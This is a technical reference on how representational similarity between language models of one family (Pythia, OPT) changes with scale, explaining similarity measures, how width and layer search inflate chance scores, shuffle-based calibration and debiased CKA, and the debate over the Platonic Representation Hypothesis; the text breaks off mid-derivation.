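# How representational similarity between models of one family changes with model scale

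## Model families, hidden states and the three questions

A model family is a set of language models with the same design that a developer trains at several sizes on the same or nearly the same text. The members differ in their number of parameters (the values set during training) and usually in how well they predict text. To learn how size affects a model's inner workings, researchers compare the members' representations, the lists of numbers that each model computes on the way from an input to a prediction. Two models have similar representations when they arrange the same inputs in the same pattern, so that texts close together in one model are also close together in the other. This comparison is useful in practice because small models are easier to analyze, but findings from them apply to large models only to the extent that the models work alike internally.

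### Hidden states, width and depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, write the work of layer $l$ as two additions:

$$x' = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(x_{l-1})$$
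$$x_l = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Each adds an update to the token's vector. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state at that layer. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Some models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so both read $x_{l-1}$ and the layer adds both outputs at once, but the hidden state is defined the same way.

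Width is the number of entries in the hidden state, and depth is the number of layers. Relative depth is a layer's position divided by the number of layers, so layer 3 of 6 and layer 12 of 24 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

If two models have different widths, we cannot compare them by feeding them the same text and subtracting one hidden state from the other. The hidden state for each token has 512 numbers in the smallest of the Pythia models described below and 5,120 in the largest, and no rule pairs the 512 with any particular 512 of the 5,120.

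Comparing hidden states entry by entry fails even when the two models have equal width. Suppose a model with two-entry hidden states places "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.9, 0.1) and "Tuesday" at (0, 1). A second model places them at (0, 1), (−0.1, 0.9) and (−1, 0). Every entry differs, but the second arrangement is the first rotated by ninety degrees, so the distances between the words are the same. Later layers can use either arrangement equally well if their weights are rotated to match, so little in training favors one over the other.

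Trained models have slightly less freedom than this. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that individual coordinates can carry special significance in trained models, contrary to theoretical expectation. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. But a coordinate that stands out in one model need not mean the same thing in another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that independently trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation, and that fitting one rotation on a single batch of text removes the difference. Those experiments go up to Pythia-70M, at the small end of the range that matters here.

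Any usable comparison must depend on properties that don't change when the hidden states are rotated. Scores such as CKA (centered kernel alignment) compare the two models' patterns of similarities among many inputs. Other methods fit a map from one model's hidden states to the other's and check how well it predicts them.

### Pythia and OPT

Much of the evidence comes from two families. The research group EleutherAI built Pythia for studies of this kind. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy of it without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, every model saw the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. (The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so those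 models went through it about one and a half times.)

The group also released 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, for each model: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every thousandth step. Researchers can therefore compare the 70M and 12B models after both have trained on exactly the same text.

| Model | Non-embedding parameters | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Width of each head |
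|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| Pythia-160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 |
| Pythia-410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |
| Pythia-1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 |
| Pythia-12B | 11.33 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 |

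Attention heads are the parallel units in a layer's attention component. The non-embedding count leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors back into tokens. These tables hold most of the parameters in small models. They account for about 73% of the smallest Pythia model's parameters and about 4% of the 12B model's, based on the totals on EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-70M*. Biderman and colleagues recommend the non-embedding count for measuring size in most analyses, and the Pythia ratios below use it.

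Two versions of the suite are available. In the original release, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models trained on batches twice as large as those used for the other models, and the learning rate fell to zero for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak for the rest. Biderman and colleagues retrained all the models with uniform settings and replaced the old ones in March 2023, keeping the originals available under the label "v0". They found no change in their results, which is reassuring about benchmarks but doesn't directly show whether the v0 models' hidden states compare in the same way.

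The original suite has one training run per size and dataset, so a difference between two sizes could be due to the seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights. Biderman and colleagues decided against repeat runs because 25 seeds would have cost roughly 10 million US dollars in computing. The project's README, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, now lists nine more seeds for each of five sizes up to 410M parameters, including two new sizes, 14M and 31M.

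Meta AI's OPT family covers a wider range of sizes than Pythia but is less tightly controlled. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists nine sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with 12 to 96 layers and widths from 768 to 12,288. The largest model has about 1,400 times as many total parameters as the smallest, compared with about 170 times for Pythia. The training corpus contains roughly 180 billion tokens from Reddit, books, stories, news and parts of the Pile.

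OPT's training recipe varies with model size. Batches grow from half a million tokens for the two smallest models to four million at 13B and 30B, then shrink to two million for the two largest. When training of the 175B model diverged, the team restarted it from earlier checkpoints and lowered the learning rate by hand. Biderman and colleagues note that the training data are not public and that outsiders can get fewer than ten checkpoints, only for the 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B models. With so few checkpoints, OPT is poor for studying how models change during training, but it is good for comparing finished models across a wide range of sizes.

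OPT-350M also departs from its family's design, although its entry in the OPT paper's table looks regular, with 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024. It applies layer normalisation, an operation that shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, at a different point. The family's usual design normalises a copy of the hidden state before attention and leaves the running sum unchanged. The settings file for the released model, Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json*, turns this off, and *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) confirms that the released model normalises after attention instead. The same file sets the word vectors to only 512 entries, which the model has to expand to 1,024. The Hugging Face documentation for OPT uses opt-350m as its example of this arrangement.

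Both departures affect the hidden states that similarity studies compare. Normalising after the addition rescales the hidden state itself, and the expanded word vectors can span at most 512 of the 1,024 available dimensions when they enter the first layer. An odd score for OPT-350M is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size, and a trend across OPT should still hold without that model.

### A family does not isolate size

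Several properties change together across a model family. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) applied CKA to Pythia in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* and found that the similarity between layers within one model changes with model size. They note that depth and width grow together in the suite while prediction error falls, so the trend could equally be with prediction quality. The same problem affects comparisons between models. If two large models resemble each other, the reason may be their size, their width, or that both are good at the task.

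The dimensions of the Pythia models also do not grow in proportion to one another. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, eight fewer than Pythia-410M, but is twice as wide. It has half as many heads, each four times as wide. It is also the only model in the suite trained in the bf16 number format. The others were trained in fp16, but in that format the 1B model's training error spiked late in the run and did not recover. Pythia-2.8B has heads 80 entries wide, while the next smaller and next larger models have heads 128 entries wide. Brown and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its unusually low similarity to other models in the family. The peak learning rate drops by a factor of eight from the smallest model to the largest. The ratio of width to number of layers also varies irregularly, from 43 in the 410M model to 142 in the 12B model.

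Despite the irregular steps between sizes, three pairs of Pythia models differ almost only in width. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers and 16 heads, but the second is twice as wide. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 layers and 32 heads, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. The 70M model and the later 31M model both have six layers and eight heads. The width of each head also changes within each pair, as does the learning rate in the two larger pairs. No pair differs almost only in depth. The closest is 1B and 1.4B, which have the same width and 16 and 24 layers respectively, but their heads and number format also differ.

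### Three questions, and three accounts of the small model

Research on these families bears on three questions. Do larger members resemble each other more than smaller members do? Do features recur across sizes? What does a small model correspond to inside a large one? A feature here is one direction in a sparse dictionary, together with the inputs that activate it. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, chosen so that each hidden state is approximately the sum of a few of them.

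The answers to these questions can differ. An overall similarity score depends mainly on the directions along which hidden states vary most, so two models could score high even if thousands of rarely active features in one have no counterpart in the other.

Pythia-70M, with 6 layers, and Pythia-410M, with 24, illustrate the question of correspondence. In the **early-layers account**, the small model corresponds to the beginning of the large one. Its layer 3 matches the large model's layer 3, its layer 6 matches layer 6, and layers 7 to 24 carry out processing that the small model never reaches. Evidence for this account would be a best match at the same absolute position, with nothing in the small model resembling the large model's late layers. A strict version can't be quite right, because the small model must produce a prediction at its last layer, and the large model doesn't have to at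 layer 6. Some deviation at the very end of the small model would therefore not refute the account.

On the **stretched-computation account**, the large model takes the same steps as the small one but spreads them over more layers. Each layer of the small model then corresponds to about four layers of the large one, so layer 3 matches layer 12 and layer 6 matches layer 24. The best matches should fall at equal relative depth.

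If the two models differ in depth, these two accounts make different predictions for every layer of the small model, and the difference is clearest in the later layers. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of layers, so both accounts predict that layer 12 matches layer 12, and comparing these models can't show which account is right. The best match may also be hard to identify. Each layer only adds an update to a running sum, so neighbouring layers tend to look alike, and a "best match" at layer 12 means little if layers 8 to 16 score almost as high. A mixture of the two accounts is also possible. For example, a fixed number of opening layers could work on word pieces, with stretching only in the layers after them.

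The **coarser-version account** concerns content instead of position. On this account, the small model draws the common distinctions that the large model draws but lacks the finer or rarer ones. Both models might separate French from English and verbs from nouns, while only the 24-layer model separates two technical senses of one word. If this account is right, the large model's hidden states would predict the small model's well, but the small model's would predict the large model's less completely, with the errors concentrated in rare or subtle distinctions. In dictionaries, most of the small model's features would have matches in the large model, while many of the large model's features would have none in the small model. Sometimes several features of the large model would divide up one feature of the small model.

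However, a difference in how well each model predicts the other is weak support on its own, because predicting 512 numbers from 1,024 is easier than the reverse, whatever the numbers mean. The content of the unpredicted part therefore matters more than its size.

The coarser-version and stretched-computation accounts can both be true, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. A large model could go through the small model's steps in the same order, over more layers, and make finer distinctions at each step.

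### Larger pairs are usually closer pairs

The claim that larger models are more alike doesn't specify which pairs to compare. Suppose Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B are more similar to each other than Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B are. The 12B model has 1.8 times as many non-embedding parameters as the 6.9B model, which has about 340 times as many as the 70M model. The same result could occur if similarity depended only on the ratio between the models' sizes, regardless of their absolute size.

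Comparing each model with its next larger neighbour doesn't remove the problem, because the size steps between Pythia models get smaller. The first two steps multiply the parameter count by 4.5 and 3.6, and none of the next five exceeds 2.7. Neighbouring models could therefore become more similar as size increases even in a family with no convergence. OPT's steps are more even from 1.3B upward, each multiplying total parameters by about 1.9 to 2.7.

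A fair test compares pairs of models with the same size ratio at different scales. In Pythia, the steps from 70M to 160M and from 2.8B to 12B are nearly an exact match, at 4.5 times each, but depth doubles in the small pair and grows by only an eighth in the large one. The steps from 160M to 1B and from 1.4B to 12B are both about 9.4 times and match better in shape. Depth grows by a third in the first pair and by half in the second, and width grows by factors of 2.7 and 2.5. However, this comparison includes the irregular 1B model.

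The cleanest design is to train several models of the same size with different seeds, measure how similar they are, and repeat at larger sizes. The two models in each pair then have the same shape and parameter count (a size ratio of one), so any trend comes from the scale of the pair and the better prediction that comes with it. The public Pythia seeds allow this comparison only up to 410M parameters, well below the sizes at which most claims about large models begin.

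## How similarity is scored and how model size inflates the score

To compare two models, researchers run the same $n$ inputs through both and collect each model's hidden states in a table. The first model's table, $X$, has one row per input and $d_x$ columns, where $d_x$ is the model's width. The second model's table, $Y$, has one row for each of the same inputs and $d_y$ columns, where $d_y$ is the second model's width. A row may hold the hidden state of one token or the average over all tokens in a text. A similarity measure then reduces the two tables to a single number.

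Many such measures exist, and researchers have no general way to tell which is right. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) benchmark 24 of them. They point out that two models can be alike in accuracy, robustness or the features they rely on, and that no single ground truth covers all of these. The meaning of a score of 0.8 therefore depends on which differences the measure detects and on the score that two unrelated models would get, which can rise with model size.

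### Four measures

Linear CKA starts by subtracting each column's mean from both tables, which gives $X_c$ and $Y_c$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c\rVert_F\,\lVert Y_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to a constant, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every entry of one model's hidden state and every entry of the other's. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

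An equivalent way to compute CKA works on inputs instead of entries. For each model, the inner products of every pair of centered hidden states form an $n \times n$ table. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. The size of the tables doesn't depend on the models' widths, so CKA can compare a 512-wide model with a 5,120-wide one.

SVCCA first keeps only the directions along which each model's hidden states vary most. It then finds the pair of directions, one from each model, along which the two models' hidden states correlate most strongly. It repeats this step for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations.

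Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, it computes a dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, often one minus the correlation between their hidden states. The score is the rank correlation between the two models' lists of dissimilarities, so it is high if both models rank the pairs in roughly the same order from most to least alike.

Mutual nearest neighbours uses only the inputs closest to each input. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first model, and $N_Y(i)$ the same for the second, then

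$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 0.3 with $k=10$ means that, on average, three of an input's ten closest inputs are the same in both models.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score alone | Changes that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotating or reflecting the hidden states, multiplying them all by one number, adding one vector to them all | Stretching some directions more than others |
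| SVCCA | Any invertible linear map within the directions it keeps | Stretching that changes which directions it keeps |
| RSA | Any distortion that preserves the order of the dissimilarities | Rotation, if the dissimilarity is based on correlation |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Any distortion that leaves every input with the same $k$ closest inputs | Moving inputs into or out of a neighbourhood |

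Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, note that RSA is sensitive to rotation. This happens because a correlation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, and rotating the vector changes that average. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances.

The row for CKA implies that two models in a family can have low CKA even if the larger one holds everything the smaller one holds, but with some directions stretched. A fitted linear map could still recover the smaller model's hidden states exactly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the related point that raw linear CKA and raw RSA both change when a model scales its features unequally, duplicates them or adds redundant ones.

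### CKA depends mostly on the largest directions

We can rewrite CKA in terms of each model's principal directions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the first model's hidden states along its $i$-th direction, $\mu_j$ the variance of the second model's along its $j$-th, and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between the two models' values along them. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

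The score weights each squared correlation by the product of the variances of the two directions being compared, one from each model. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another in both models, agreement along it counts 10,000 times as much.

Suppose two models, each 512 wide, agree perfectly on one direction and share nothing else. If that direction has 100 times the variance of each of the other 511, CKA is $100^2/(100^2+511)$, or 0.95, although the shared direction accounts for only 16% of the total variance. With plenty of inputs, SVCCA with 20 directions kept per model would be about 0.05 for the same pair, because only one of the 20 correlations would be high. A few entries with very large activations can therefore produce a high CKA between models that differ in almost every other direction.

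The same weighting can also hide a real match. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyzes a case where one representation is a copy of another plus a large amount of irrelevant noise. As the noise grows, linear CKA falls to at most the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is here the number of dimensions the original occupies and $P$ is the number of inputs. The copied part is still intact, but the noise accounts for most of the variance.

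This problem also affects mutual nearest neighbours, but less. Each direction contributes to the squared distance between two inputs in proportion to its variance, not its variance squared, so the dominant direction in the 512-wide example would supply 16% of a typical squared distance. Scores on both measures depend on whether researchers clip extreme values or rescale the hidden states first.

### Wider models score higher by chance

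A score is hard to interpret without its null baseline, the value the measure gives when the pairing of inputs between the models is shuffled. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for CKA this baseline is positive and grows with width.

Take two tables of pure noise with $n$ rows, in which every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of all the others. The true covariance between any column of $X$ and any column of $Y$ is zero. But CKA uses covariances estimated from $n$ inputs, and each estimate scatters around zero with variance $1/(n-1)$. Because CKA squares the estimates before adding them, positive and negative errors don't cancel. There are $d_x d_y$ pairs of columns, so if $\tilde C$ is the table of estimated covariances,

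$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

To see what this does to the score, we also need the denominator. The numbers that follow are this reference's own calculation, and they apply to noise, not to trained models. In a table of noise with $d$ columns, the covariances of the columns with one another include $d$ diagonal entries near 1 and about $d^2$ off-diagonal entries whose squares average $1/(n-1)$. Their squares add up to about $d+d^2/(n-1)$. For two tables of equal width,

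$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d+d^2/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{d+n-1}$$

With 1,024 inputs, two tables of random noise would score 0.33 if both have a width of 512, the width of Pythia-70M, and 0.83 if both have a width of 5,120, the width of Pythia-12B. One table of each width would score 0.53. Noise alone would therefore produce the ranking expected if models converge as they grow, with the large pair scoring highest, the mixed pair next and the small pair lowest. Bringing the noise score at width 5,120 below 0.05 would take about 97,000 inputs.

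Murphy and colleagues' approximation for random tables simplifies to $d/(d+n+1)$ when the tables have equal width, which agrees with these figures to two decimals. In a simulation, they also compared a fixed random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. CKA rose with the number of columns even though the tables were unrelated.

For mutual nearest neighbours the calculation is shorter. If the models are unrelated, the $k$ closest inputs in one model are a random draw from the $n-1$ available inputs, and each has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of being among the $k$ closest in the other. The baseline is therefore

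$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mKNN}]=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$, this is just under 0.01 at any width. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA's baseline stayed near zero. SVCCA's baseline depended little on width because SVCCA first reduces every model to a small, fixed number of directions.

Width also inflates CKA between related models. Gröger and colleagues consider two tables built from a shared signal plus separate noise, with a true CKA of $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the share of each table's variance that comes from the signal. If $n$ stays fixed and width grows without limit, the measured CKA tends to 1 whatever $\rho$ is. For a true CKA of 0.25 and 1,024 inputs, the approximation above gives a measured CKA of about 0.50 at width 512 and 0.88 at width 5,120.

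Real hidden states behave less extremely, because their variance is not spread evenly over all directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible shuffles:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions that carry the variance. It is $d$ if all $d$ directions have equal variance and 1 if one direction has all of it. Width affects the baseline only through this effective dimension. The 512-wide example with one dominant direction has an effective dimension of about 35, so its baseline on 1,024 inputs is about 0.03 instead of 0.33. The large activations that make CKA a poor summary of the whole hidden state therefore also keep width from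 inflating the score.

Wider trained models do have higher baselines in two families of vision models. Gröger and colleagues compared members of the DINOv2 and AugReg families, in which the training data and objective stay fixed while width grows. Using the same 1,024 images for every comparison, they measured how high CKA could plausibly go by chance. That level rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

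### Searching more layers finds higher scores

Researchers seldom know in advance which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so many score every pair of layers and report the highest result. Two models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers have $L_A \times L_B$ pairs. Two 6-layer models like Pythia-70M have 36 pairs, and two 36-layer models like Pythia-12B have 1,296. The highest of 1,296 chance scores will tend to exceed the highest of 36, so deeper models tend to look more alike even if their representations are unrelated.

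Gröger and colleagues give an upper bound on this inflation. If chance scores have mean $\mu$, and scores far above it are no more common than under a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs is at most $\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$ for some constant $C$. This holds even if the scores of different pairs depend on one another. The number of pairs rises from 36 for the smallest Pythia models to 1,296 for the largest, and because 1,296 is the square of 36, the allowance above $\mu$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The real inflation is probably smaller, since neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and the 1,296 pairs therefore amount to far fewer independent comparisons.

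Depth adds to the inflation caused by width, because every layer pair starts from the positive baseline that width produces, and a deeper model has more pairs to search for the highest score. In a simulation by Gröger and colleagues, with independent noise at every layer and eight times as many columns as inputs, the highest CKA was larger for 128-layer models than for 2-layer models.

### Calibration by shuffling

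To correct for this inflation, Gröger and colleagues propose measuring the chance level for each pair of models and subtracting it from the similarity score.

1. Score every layer of model A against every layer of model B and keep the highest score, $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in model B, so that each text in A now has a random partner in B. Use the same shuffle for all of B's layers, score all the layer pairs again and keep the highest score.
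3. Repeat the shuffling 200 to 500 times.
4. Sort the shuffled results together with $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and read off a threshold $\tau$ near the top of the chance range, normally at the 95th percentile. With 200 shuffles, $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 sorted values.
5. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

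If the researcher chose a single pair of layers beforehand, the same steps apply without the search. Shuffling preserves each model's width, effective dimension and extreme values and breaks only the correspondence between inputs, so the threshold needs no assumption about how hidden states are distributed. Any search over layer pairs must be repeated in every shuffle, because the inflation with depth remained when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair separately and then took the maximum.

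Calibration can reverse a trend as well as shrink it. Suppose two small models have a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.33, while two large models have a raw score of 0.88 and a threshold of 0.83. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.40 to 0.29.

Murphy and colleagues had already shown that a score can mislead without this check. They compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For magnetic recordings (MEG), ordinary CKA was as high with the pictures shuffled as with the correct pairing. For fMRI scans, the correct pairing scored only slightly higher, so most of the apparent similarity did not depend on which picture a person had seen.

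### Debiased CKA

For CKA alone, a correction to the formula can replace the shuffling. The bias comes from the diagonals of the two $n \times n$ tables of inner products. A diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so it is large and positive in both models, whether or not the models are related. The correction leaves the diagonals out. Let $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ be the inner products of inputs $i$ and $j$ in the two models before centering. Without the diagonals, row $i$ adds up to $a_i$ in the first table and $b_i$ in the second, and the whole tables add up to $A$ and $B$. The corrected estimate of the models' agreement is

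$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\sum_{i\neq j}a_{ij}\,b_{ij}-\frac{2\sum_i a_i b_i}{n-2}+\frac{A\,B}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right)$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is the unnormalised quantity in CKA's numerator. The first term inside the brackets sums the products of matching entries in the two tables, and the other terms account for centering. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and in both parts of the denominator, and can be slightly negative.

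Shi and colleagues prove that the average debiased CKA over all shuffles is exactly zero at any width, provided the estimates in the denominator are positive. Their formula for its spread gives a typical chance deviation of about 0.0014 on 1,024 inputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs, using 25,000 inputs and widths of 1,024 and 2,048. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, shuffling and debiasing gave closely matching results for CKA. Shuffling also works for measures that have no corrected formula, and it can account for the search over layers.

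Debiasing removes the error from having few inputs, but not the error from observing only part of a network. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA comes out too low when researchers record only some of the units in each system, and that this error grows with effective dimension. The problem matters a lot for brain recordings but less for language models, where researchers can read every entry of the hidden state. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) objects more broadly that existing corrections for overconfident similarity claims, including the work of Gröger and colleagues, don't account for a biased choice of inputs or units. For example, calibrating a score computed on encyclopedia text doesn't show how two models compare on computer code.

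### The re-analysis of 204 vision-language pairs

Gröger and colleagues applied their method to evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. The vision models processed 1,024 images, and the language models processed the images' captions. Each pair's score was the highest similarity between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, which for some models was well within the range where chance affects the score.

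Before calibration, linear CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability, ranked by how well the models predict text. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours with $k=10$ barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
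| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, which supports the finding that the models have something in common. The link between similarity and capability did weaken. For linear CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so the phrase "largely disappears" in the paper's abstract fits some of the other measures better.

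Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are or on the overall geometry. For most pairs, a version of CKA restricted to very short distances showed no agreement beyond chance. Because similarity has no ground-truth scale, they report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence and do not claim to prove or disprove it. The method also assumes that inputs are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, as tokens from the same document do, a valid shuffle has to preserve the groups.

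### Replies to the re-analysis

Two replies appeared in the autumn of 2026. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that CKA and mutual nearest neighbours differ in two respects. CKA is global and depends on distances, while mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which inputs are close. To separate these differences, they built a global measure that disregards distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length, and counted the links shared by two models' trees. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap generally rose with model size after calibration, as mutual nearest neighbours did. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the trend flattened for both trees and neighbourhoods. They interpret this as evidence that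 distances don't converge, whether local or global.

The minimum spanning tree may be a less global measure than it seems. Shi and colleagues prove that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. They found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language trees, so tree overlap mostly repeated nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=1$.

Shi and colleagues also challenge the calibration. CKA's baseline varies between layers because their effective dimensions differ. When the score is the maximum over layer pairs, the threshold follows the largest baseline among those pairs, which may not belong to the best-matching pair. If that baseline grows faster than the best score as models in a family get larger, calibration removes or reverses the trend in similarity, even though the best-matching layers have not changed.

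They tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with the same 17 vision models, and measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size. Calibrating the maximum changed this correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. For Pythia, from 70M to 6.9B, it hardly changed, going from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, and prepared the hidden states as in the original work on the hypothesis, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. The evidence from LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA is thin because they tested only three sizes of each.

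These papers report conflicting results for debiased CKA, and the conflict is unresolved. Debiased CKA has a baseline of zero, so calibrating it should change it little, and Shi and colleagues found that its trend moved by 0.06 or less in the four families. Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01 for the same measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first tracks size within families and the second tracks capability across all pairs, but that difference doesn't obviously explain so large a gap.

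How the hidden states are prepared can matter as much as calibration. At mid depth in the BLOOMZ family, Shi and colleagues found that CKA and mutual nearest neighbours both rose with model size (trends of 0.70 and 0.84) when they clipped extreme values and then scaled each hidden state to unit length. When they scaled without clipping, both trends reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92, so mutual nearest neighbours was no more robust than CKA here.

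Its scores also depend on the number of inputs. With $k$ fixed at 10, adding inputs brings each input's ten nearest neighbors closer to it, so the test becomes stricter. For vision-language pairs, the median score fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384, but it stayed nearly stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of images. Scores from studies that use the same $k$ on different numbers of inputs are therefore not directly comparable.

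All the trends in this dispute come from comparing a language model with a model of another modality, mostly vision. They are a reason for caution about claims that larger models in a language-model family resemble each other more, but they don't test those claims. Inflation may matter less within a family, because two models that process the same text with the same design could have a much higher true similarity, which would leave less room for width to raise the score toward its maximum of 1.

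The baseline could also rise faster when both models come from the same family. Shi and colleagues compared Pythia models of increasing size with the same vision models and found that the threshold grew by only 0.0063 for each doubling of Pythia's parameters, while the raw score grew by 0.024. But the baseline depends on the product of the two models' effective dimensions, and only the Pythia model changed in that comparison. When both models are from Pythia, both dimensions can increase with scale. The slow growth in the vision comparison therefore can't replace a shuffled baseline computed on the Pythia pairs themselves, with the same inputs and the same search over layers.

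## Theoretical reasons for and against convergence with size

There are three main theoretical reasons to expect larger models in a family to be more alike. Large models may all come close to the same best solution. Very wide networks may behave like a single, infinitely wide one. And larger models may keep the common skills that smaller models have and add rarer skills. Each argument depends on assumptions that may not hold for released families, and the third would raise similarity scores even if models represented their shared skills the same way at every size.

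### The capacity argument

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely. After calibration by Gröger and colleagues, this trend held when similarity was measured by shared neighbours but weakened when it was measured by CKA.

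They prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world of discrete events, in which every kind of observation fully identifies the event. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, then arrives at the inner products

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant}$$

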